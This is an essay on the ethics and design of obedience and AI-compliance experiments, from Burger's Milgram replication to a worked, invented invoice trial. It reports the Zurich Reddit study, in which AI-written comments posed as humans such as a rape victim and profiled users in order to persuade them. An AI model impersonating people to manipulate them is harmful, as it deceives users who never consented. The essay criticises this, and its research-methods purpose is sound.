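Jerry Burger, who designed the "obedience lite" procedure, told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50. He also used all four of Milgram's prods, and Miller asks which message participants were supposed to follow. They can ignore the fourth prod if they believe the reassurance, but if they believe the prod, the reassurance no longer protects them when they need it.

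In the file-renaming experiment, the Manitoba researchers left the phrase "no other choice" out of the robot's script. They also told participants beforehand, "It's up to you how much data you give us; you are in control," as quoted in IEEE Spectrum. The robot's last prod still told participants that the experiment required them to continue, when in fact it worked even if they left.

Researchers lose little knowledge by leaving out the harshest prods. Uzelac and Yang cite a later analysis by Burger and colleagues in which people became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful, and Kaposi's study of Milgram's tapes found that the polite first prod accounted for most of the prods' effect. Repeatedly telling participants that they can leave may lower compliance, but it makes the remaining compliance easier to interpret. Someone who has heard this three times, and stays only because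 a robot objects, cannot easily say that they felt trapped.

### Why Burger stopped at 150 volts

*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2007) recounts that when a television producer suggested repeating Milgram's experiment, Burger first answered, "It can't be done." His solution was to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of the participants who went past that point continued to 450 volts, so Burger reasoned that he could estimate how many people would finish without exposing them to the learner's later screams and silence.

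The estimate is a multiplication. In Burger's study 70% were willing to go on past 150 volts, so

$$0.70 \times 0.79 \approx 0.55$$

or about 55% would have reached 450 volts. The 79% apparently comes from the 33 people who passed 150 volts in the version that Burger copied, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 62% to 89%. That would make the projection anything from 43% to 62%. It also assumes that people who pass 150 volts today would behave afterwards as people did in the 1960s, which nobody can check without running the rest of the experiment.

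Miller finds the 150-volt solution convincing. He cites Dominic Packer's analysis of eight versions of Milgram's experiment, in which 37% of those who disobeyed did so at 150 volts, compared with 11% at the next most common point. Elms draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because 63% of those who disobeyed did so at other voltages.

The stop also prevents the procedure from testing one of Milgram's main findings, that people kept obeying while in obvious anguish. Elms thinks that without it the results are much less useful for understanding soldiers who carry out atrocities. Miller suggests that people may obey the early, mild orders fairly willingly, and only later obey against their own values. If so, the short procedure measures a different kind of obedience from the one that made Milgram famous. The same is true of the Polish experiment in which a robot gave the orders,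 because that experiment stopped at the same voltage.

### What the screening did

Burger also screened his volunteers by telephone and excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric diagnosis, current psychotherapy, serious trauma, problems with alcohol or drugs, or certain other risks, which removed about 30%. Clinical psychologists then interviewed the rest, for half an hour on average, and excluded more than 38% of them. The experimenter was a clinical psychologist who had been told to stop at any sign of excessive stress. The sample shock was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45, and the learner walked in within seconds of the experiment ending to show that he was fine.

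These exclusions left about 43% of the volunteers (0.70 × 0.62). Elms suspects that the people screened out would have disobeyed more often, because people who expect to be upset by an experiment are more likely to walk out. Obedience among the original volunteers would have been about 30% if everyone screened out had refused, and about 87% if they had all obeyed. Neither extreme is realistic, but the 70% obedience rate depends heavily on who was left. Burger also excluded people who knew of Milgram's work, and Elms thinks they would have been among the most defiant.

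Miller calls this "ethical overkill". If stopping at 150 volts prevents the worst distress, the screening may be unnecessary, and effective screening may likewise make the early stop unnecessary. Miller would keep the early stop and do far less screening, which seems right for most purposes. The early stop limits what the experimenter does to every participant, while screening depends on clinicians predicting who will be upset and changes who is being studied.

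The university's ethics board had to approve all this. Burger had served on it himself and knew that members from other fields would find it easiest to refuse. He offered the board a list of outside experts on Milgram's studies and gave it an assessment of the ethical issues by Steven Breckler, a social psychologist at the American Psychological Association. More than a year later, he had seen no sign that anyone had been harmed.

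### Safeguards in robot and chatbot studies

Researchers who put machines in charge have mostly avoided the problem of distress by choosing milder demands. Cormier and colleagues discuss the ethics of robot obedience studies and offer initial guidelines for the field. In their experiment, they replaced the suffering victim with a boring task. This protects participants well, though some still felt guilty when the robot reported them for stopping. As a result, the experiment shows little about whether people would hurt someone on a robot's orders.

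Such experiments can also harm the people running them. Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young (2017), in *Wizard of Awwws*, point out that ethics boards assess the risks to participants but generally not to the researchers, who may spend weeks secretly operating a robot that deceives people or argues with them. They report that this work had affected their own operators. An operator who dreads the next argument might also give way sooner, which would change the results.

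The UK AI Security Institute faced a different danger in its advice trial, because participants might act on GPT-4o's suggestions in their own lives. Luettgau and colleagues recruited clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors to rate examples of safe and harmful advice, then trained a small language model on the ratings to filter the advice in the trial. The model distinguished clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support.

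The researchers estimate that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message without the filter. The study lost almost no information by using it, because 22 people are too few to show how often users reject bad advice. To measure that, the researchers would have had to deliberately write bad advice and give it to hundreds of people with real problems, which no ethics board should approve.

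Google DeepMind's manipulation trial avoided this danger in finance and health by using invented products. Akbulut and colleagues consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they looked for small changes in belief and behaviour as a sign of larger risks. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it.

A compulsory quiz is better than a page of text that people can click past, but it tests only whether they understood the explanation. People can keep believing something after learning that its basis was false. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told people that they were good or bad at recognising genuine suicide notes, then revealed that the scores were made up. Many continued to rate their ability in line with the fake scores. A lingering preference for an imaginary supplement is harmless, but the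 policy part of DeepMind's trial covered real issues that participants can vote on, such as farm subsidies. Asking participants the same question a few weeks later would show whether the debriefing had worked.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the artificiality of such trials by not asking participants for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award the other person a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The study concerned opinions rather than instructions, but a test of compliance could use the same method.

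The AI's comments appeared to come from people, and in some it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over, and told their users in April 2025.

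The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, because people respond differently when they expect an AI. They said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was harmless, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are. According to the moderators, the university at first took a similar view, calling the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. It later said its ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The committee's advice was not binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

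The moderators replied that their users had come to talk to other people and had not agreed to be experimental subjects. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action.

The critics have the better case, even if the comments hurt nobody. People on that forum ask strangers to change their minds, so the influence itself was close to what they wanted. But the deception went much further than hiding a hypothesis. Someone who argues with a supposed rape victim may hold back, or confide things they would never tell a machine. The deception was also not clearly necessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum by showing AI replies to separate evaluators, without deceiving the forum's users. Because the researchers never asked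 who the users were, they could not exclude children or people in distress, or check on them afterwards.

### The people researchers leave out

Researchers who ask for consent usually exclude the people most likely to be harmed. Burger screened them out, and Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied a single session in the general population rather than the intensive or crisis use that has caused the most concern.

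Such exclusions may hardly affect the average. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are in crisis and that 90% of them would follow a dangerous suggestion, compared with 60% of everyone else:

$$0.95 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 61.5\%$$

A trial that excludes people in crisis would produce an estimate of 60%, which is almost right for the whole population but far too low for the people most at risk, and making the trial larger would not correct this error.

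The argument for excluding vulnerable people is that they may be unable to give informed consent and that researchers may be unable to undo the harm. A child may not understand what a study involves, and someone with paranoid delusions may take the debriefing as further proof of a plot. If a researcher tells a suicidal person to do something harmful to see whether they comply, a mistake could be fatal, and no knowledge gained would justify that risk.

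The case against excluding teenagers and people with mental illness from research rests on the Belmont Report's principle of justice. Companies already offer chatbots to both groups, so excluding them leaves them exposed to products that nobody has tested on people like them. Medicine had a similar problem for decades, when drug companies rarely tested medicines on children and doctors had to guess at doses. A 2003 US law now lets regulators require trials in children for many new drugs.

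Both arguments can be right about different experiments. American rules allow research on children if the risk is minimal, a parent gives permission and the child agrees. Vollmer and colleagues had children take a harmless visual test alongside robots, and a researcher could similarly test whether teenagers follow a chatbot's pointless rule about when to press a button. For people in crisis, a study could compare an ordinary chatbot with one that has extra safeguards, with a clinician watching and no instruction designed to harm. This could show which safeguards help, though not how many people obey a dangerous order. Virtual victims and simulated users can replace some of the riskiest tests, but the results are less certain.

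### Legal limits and company reviewers

The European Union's AI Act bans some of the behaviour that these experiments are meant to detect. Article 5 prohibits marketing or using an AI system that changes people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only if the system causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". An experiment in which someone risks a pound on an invented fund falls well short of that threshold.

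The Act also exempts AI systems that somebody develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product's release. The exemptions have gaps. A commercial chatbot is not a system built solely for research, so an academic who uses one to manipulate people cannot safely rely on the research exemption. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Google DeepMind's imaginary investment platform looks like a simulated environment, while a Reddit forum plainly is not one. (DeepMind's participants were in Britain, the United States and India, so the Act probably did not apply to them anyway.)

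The ban on manipulation might not have applied to the Zurich experiment even for European users, because it is hard to show that a changed opinion about a debating topic caused significant harm. Data-protection law could be stricter, since researchers need a special justification to process information about the political opinions of people in the EU. Neither law replaces an ethics committee, which can object to a study because participants did not consent.

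Studies inside companies may not need outside approval. American federal rules on human research mainly bind institutions that receive federal money, so a company that pays for its own study usually falls outside them. For example, in 2012 Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week to see whether their own posts would change, relying on its general terms of use for consent. When the results appeared in 2014, the journal published a statement of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules.

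An internal committee chaired by independent academics reviewed Google DeepMind's manipulation trial. That is better than letting a product team approve its own experiment, and Akbulut and colleagues also published their materials, so outsiders can criticise the design. But the company set up the committee, and outsiders see the materials only after participants have taken part. A company that only compares two versions of a chatbot to see which one users obey more often could call it product testing and skip committee review.

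## How to design a test of AI-induced compliance

No study so far has all the parts that a test of undue compliance needs. The coins task compared ChatGPT with a person but had no group without a rule, and the British advice trial included almost no bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. Both works mainly concern "uplift", how much AI improves people's performance, so their advice needs adapting when the question is whether people do what an AI tells them.

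The example used from here on is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

### A wrong instruction that does no harm

A company wants to know whether office staff will skip a required check when an AI assistant tells them to. It recruits people online for a paid trial of invoice software, in which each person processes 20 made-up invoices. Under the written procedure, clerks must compare the account number on any invoice of $50 or more with a register of suppliers. This takes about 20 seconds, and nobody can waive it. Clerks should release invoices under $50 at once, without a check. On the fifth invoice, for $80, a message appears beside the form: "Skip the account check on this invoice and release it."

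Obeying is wrong because it breaks the written procedure. It also appears to cost the clerk money, since this invoice has a wrong account number and each such invoice released takes 50 cents off a $2 bonus. But the researchers send no payments, and they give everyone the full bonus at the end, when they explain what they staged.

The message gives no reason because a reason such as "I have already checked this account" would give clerks some evidence that the check was unnecessary, and obeying might then be sensible. Before the trial, the researchers show the procedure and the message to 50 office workers and ask what a clerk ought to do. If more than a few say the clerk should obey, the instruction is not clearly wrong and needs rewriting.

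### Four arms

| Arm | Message | Invoice | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | A neutral notice: "Invoice 5 of 20" | $80 | How many clerks skip the check anyway |
| Human, wrong | "Skip the account check…" | $80 | Compliance with a person |
| AI, wrong | The same words | $80 | Undue compliance with an AI |
| AI, correct | The same words | $40 | Compliance with an instruction that clerks should follow |

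Because the wording is the same in the last two arms, clerks can tell the good instruction from the bad one only by looking at the amount and remembering the procedure. A clerk who refuses the good one spends 20 seconds on a needless check. The no-instruction arm also includes a $40 invoice, to show how many clerks would skip that check unprompted.

The 33 guidelines recommend giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI. But a visibly silent assistant can distort the baseline, just as an alarm that stays silent can. The neutral company notice avoids both problems because it fills the same space without suggesting that an AI is watching.

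The human and the AI need the same formal position, so here both have the title "shift assistant", and neither can see what the clerk does or affect the clerk's pay. If the human were a manager, any difference in compliance could be due to the manager's authority rather than to being human. An employer that plans to replace managers with software should add an arm with a human manager, because its staff would be moving from a manager to software.

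### Making the AI's authorship believable

The simplest way to convince people that an AI wrote the message is to have an AI write it. The researchers give a language model an outdated manual that requires account checks on invoices starting at $100 instead of $50, ask it to guide the clerks, and record its messages. They then give the same manual to a human assistant, who chooses from the model's messages. If both send "Skip the account check on this invoice and release it", the researchers can truthfully attribute the message to either one. An outdated manual is also a realistic source of error for a workplace assistant.

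Clerks in the invoice trial must notice who sent the message. Researchers can quiz them on this before they start, as Suri and colleagues did, and name the source again just before they choose, as in the coins task.

A live chatbot would be more realistic than recorded messages, because clerks could ask it to explain its instructions. But its answers would differ from one clerk to the next, and its developer might change it during the trial. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing more requests after an update and could not get the earlier version back. It makes sense to run the trial with recorded messages first, then with a live chatbot whose model the developer agrees not to change.

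### Demand effects and suspicion

People usually know when they are dealing with an AI, so their expectations of it affect the results. This is mostly acceptable in a test of compliance, since a clerk who obeys because AI systems seem to know the rules would probably do the same at work. Obedience meant to please the researchers is more of a problem because it might not carry over to the workplace.

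The example limits this demand effect because the researchers' own written procedure forbids the action demanded in the message, so a clerk who wants to please the researchers has a reason to do the check. Some clerks may still guess that the trial is about obeying AI and act as they think the researchers hope they will.

Two extra groups can measure how much such guesses matter. The researchers tell one group that they expect people to follow the messages, and the other that they expect people to ignore them. If 67% of the first group and 61% of the second skip the check, even openly stated expectations change the result by only 6 percentage points. The margin in the ChatGPT study is based on an estimate of this kind from the election study by Suri and colleagues, but that estimate applies to the coins task, so a new task needs its own estimate.

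Researchers should ask about suspicion after the clerk's choice but before the debriefing, starting with an open question, such as what the clerk thinks the trial was about. Clerks who skipped the check may still claim disbelief as an excuse, as Milgram's participants may have done. The researchers can therefore stop a separate group of about 100 clerks when the message appears and ask what they make of it, before they have made a choice they might want to excuse.

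The main analysis should include suspicious clerks. If a message from an AI arouses more suspicion than one from a person, excluding suspicious clerks would make the two groups less comparable. A second analysis can exclude them to check whether the result changes.

Clerks may also get help from elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools on their own, and that participants who know each other may share information. A clerk in the no-instruction arm who asks a chatbot whether to bother with the check is no longer part of a true baseline. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to getting outside help without losing their pay.

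### How many clerks

Suppose the researchers expect 64% of clerks to skip the check for the AI, as many as followed ChatGPT's rule in the coins task, and want to detect a gap if only 54% do so for the human. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size. The number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.64 \times 0.36 + 0.54 \times 0.46\,]}{0.10^2} \approx 375$$

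where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives can mislead a young field. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required number to about 640.

Showing that the AI and the human have practically the same influence takes more people. With a margin of 6.7 points and a true difference of zero,

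$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36}{0.067^2} \approx 880$$

The 1.645 comes from the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test, each at the 5% level. The result must pass both tests, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each, which gives 1.282. If the true difference is 2 points instead of zero, the required sample size rises to about 1,300.

Suri and colleagues had about 490 people in each group. With groups that size, their study had only about a 41% chance of passing the equivalence test even if the true difference was exactly zero. Their result did pass, and the small sample does not invalidate it, but a new study with the same sample size would fail the test more often than not.

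The invoice trial could assign 880 clerks to each of the two arms with a wrong instruction and 375 to each of the other two, for a total of 2,510. Participants in the coins study earned an average of $3.36 for about 16 minutes. Paying the clerks at that rate would cost roughly $8,400, plus the recruitment website's fees.

Comparing effects between groups takes about four times as many people as comparing two arms with the same precision. Testing whether the AI's instruction has more influence in India than in Britain takes four arms, as does testing whether a trait is specific to AI. That is twice as many arms, and each needs about twice as many people. With compliance near 60% throughout, detecting a 10-point gap between two arms takes about 750 people in total, while detecting a 10-point difference between two countries' effects takes about 3,000. The effects may well differ by less than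 that, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 12,000.

### Comparing populations fairly

Researchers usually check a translation by having a second person translate it back without seeing the original. This catches changes in meaning but can miss changes in politeness. Office workers in each country should therefore also judge how forceful the message sounds, compared with a colleague's suggestion and a manager's order in their own language. The researchers can then choose wordings that fall at about the same point between the two in every language.

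Questionnaires need a further check, called measurement invariance. A scale is invariant if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of one answer is

$$\text{answer} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{trust} + \text{error}$$

where λ is how strongly trust affects the answer and τ is the starting point. If λ is the same in both countries, researchers can compare how trust relates to compliance. To compare average levels of trust, they need τ to be the same too. Otherwise a country whose people rarely choose "strongly agree" will look distrustful.

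A comparison can easily fail even within one country, as the trust questions in the ChatGPT study show. People in the AI group rated whether they trusted a human decision more than an AI's, while people in the human group rated whether they trusted *their own* decision more than another user's. Average trust was nearly the same, at 2.87 and 2.83 out of 5, but one of the five questions meant different things to the two groups, so the averages are weak evidence that trust was equal.

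The bonus should also be worth the same share of local wages in each country. Akbulut and colleagues offered $3 in the United States, £3 in Britain and ₹180 (about $2) in India. Researchers running the invoice trial could offer ten minutes' clerical wages in each country, and ask people in a pilot how much they would mind losing the bonus.

Paid panels differ in quality, which matters because a clerk who misread the $50 rule looks the same as one who obeyed the assistant. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, an older comparison, found large differences between recruitment websites in participants' attention, comprehension and dishonesty. Without extra filters, only Prolific did well on every measure. But even careful panel members earn money by following instructions, so researchers should repeat the trial with people from temporary-work agencies or with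 an employer's own staff.

An employer that introduces an assistant office by office can compare the offices that have it with those that don't yet. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway, so they could arrange the order to allow a comparison at little extra cost. With the agreement of staff and an ethics committee, the employer could add made-up invoices to the real queue and block the payments, much as companies test employees with fake phishing emails.

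### Varying the situation

A single version of the task gives one number for one situation. Five features seem especially likely to change it:

| Feature | Milder version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A wrong release costs 50 cents | It costs the whole $2 bonus |
| Reversibility | Clerks can reopen the invoice later | Release is final |
| Time pressure | No clock | 30 seconds per invoice |
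| Repetition | The wrong instruction comes first | It follows ten correct ones |
| Formal role | "Shift assistant" | "Shift supervisor" |

These make 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the separate effect of each feature. Each combination gets only 55 of the 880 clerks in the AI arm, but every clerk contributes to all five comparisons. To estimate the effect of time pressure, for instance, the researchers compare the 440 clerks who had a clock with the 440 who did not, which is enough to detect a difference of about 9 points.

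Time pressure may also make clerks skip checks that nobody told them to skip, so the no-instruction arm has to vary in the same ways. With 375 clerks in that arm, of whom perhaps 10% skip the check, the trial could detect a change in the *instruction effect* only if the change were at least about 13 percentage points.

In many offices a supervisor is allowed to waive a check, and following a legitimate waiver is not undue compliance. The written procedure therefore says that nobody can waive the check.

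Some changes in compliance are reasonable. If a wrong release costs four times as much, clerks should become harder to persuade, so a compliance rate that stays flat as the stakes rise is a warning sign. A higher rate after ten correct instructions is harder to judge, because the assistant has earned some trust but the clerk can still see that the invoice is for $80.

### When the model changes

Human trials are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, the experiment and its interpretation could take weeks to months. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) observes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. A developer that had to repeat the whole invoice trial for every update would probably stop running it.

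The developer can test the model and people's responses separately. How often the assistant wrongly tells someone to skip a check is a property of the model, so a computer can measure it overnight on thousands of test invoices, and the developer should do this for every version. How people respond changes more slowly, so the human trial can run once or twice a year, and whenever the assistant gets a new role or starts wording its instructions differently.

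People also change between trials, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said the same group would perform differently six months later because they would know AI better. To separate changes in people from the effect of a new AI message, each new trial should include the old recorded message beside the new one. If 64% obeyed the old message last year, and this year 58% obey it and 66% obey the new one, people have become 6 points less compliant and the new wording has added 8 points. The election study by Suri and colleagues shows that repeating a test is practical, since it used the same task in May 2024, November 2024 and April 2025.

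### What to settle beforehand

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before collecting data. For the invoice trial, it would name one main outcome, whether the clerk releases the first wrongly waived invoice without opening the register. It would also set the equivalence margin, the groups to compare and the rules for excluding people. Without it, a company with 16 versions of the task and several groups of clerks could almost always find a comparison that looks reassuring.

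Suri and colleagues registered their exclusion rules in advance, but one of their attention checks came at the end and asked which sign had changed. Putting attention checks before the instruction is safer, because the instruction can affect who passes. Clerks who quit when the message appears should stay in the analysis as people who did not comply.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives a template for stating a result without claiming more than the trial supports. For the example, the statement would read roughly: "Among American panel members processing made-up invoices in one short session, an AI's instruction raised the share who skipped a required check by 54 percentage points (95% interval 50 to 58), compared with a neutral notice."

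### Counting wrongful refusals

Suppose the company adds a warning, "The assistant can make mistakes", and tests it:

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the wrong instruction | 64% | 40% |
| Refuse the correct instruction | 10% | 35% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The warning made clerks more reluctant to follow any instruction, good or bad, and worse at telling the two apart. If only undue compliance were reported, the warning would look like a success.

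The warning's value depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 1 instruction in 1,000 is wrong, then out of 100,000 instructions the warning prevents 24 skipped checks and causes about 25,000 needless checks. At 20 seconds each, the needless checks take 139 hours, or nearly six hours for every skipped check prevented. That time is worth spending if a typical missed check loses $10,000, but not if it loses $10.

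### What result should make a developer act

The share of clerks who obey cannot settle this alone, because an assistant that almost never gives a wrong instruction does little damage even if everyone obeys it. A more useful quantity is the number of checks that people skip because of the assistant:

$$\text{extra skipped checks} = \text{invoices} \times P(\text{wrong instruction}) \times \text{instruction effect}$$

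If customers process a million invoices a day, and the assistant wrongly waives the check on 1 in 10,000, an instruction effect of 54 points produces 54 extra skipped checks a day. If the company decided before the trial that it could tolerate 10, it must cut the instruction effect to 10 points or the error rate to about 1 in 54,000. It could also change the software so that nobody can release a large invoice without opening the register.

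The decision rule should allow for uncertainty. If the limit is 10 points, the company releases the assistant only if the top of the interval for the instruction effect is below 10. If the bottom is above 10, the company fixes the assistant. If the interval includes 10, the company collects more data before release. A rule that required action only after a statistically significant result would reward companies for running small trials.

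Finding that clerks obey a human assistant just as often should not excuse the developer, because a person with an outdated manual misleads one office, while a model with the same manual misleads every customer at once. A low average effect should not excuse the developer either if the effect is large in a subgroup such as newly hired clerks, though the trial needs enough of them to detect this.

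Counting extra errors works when the losses are small, frequent and repairable. But skipping a check on a drug dose could kill someone, and even one death may be too many, so the developer should make that check impossible to skip regardless of the trial's results.
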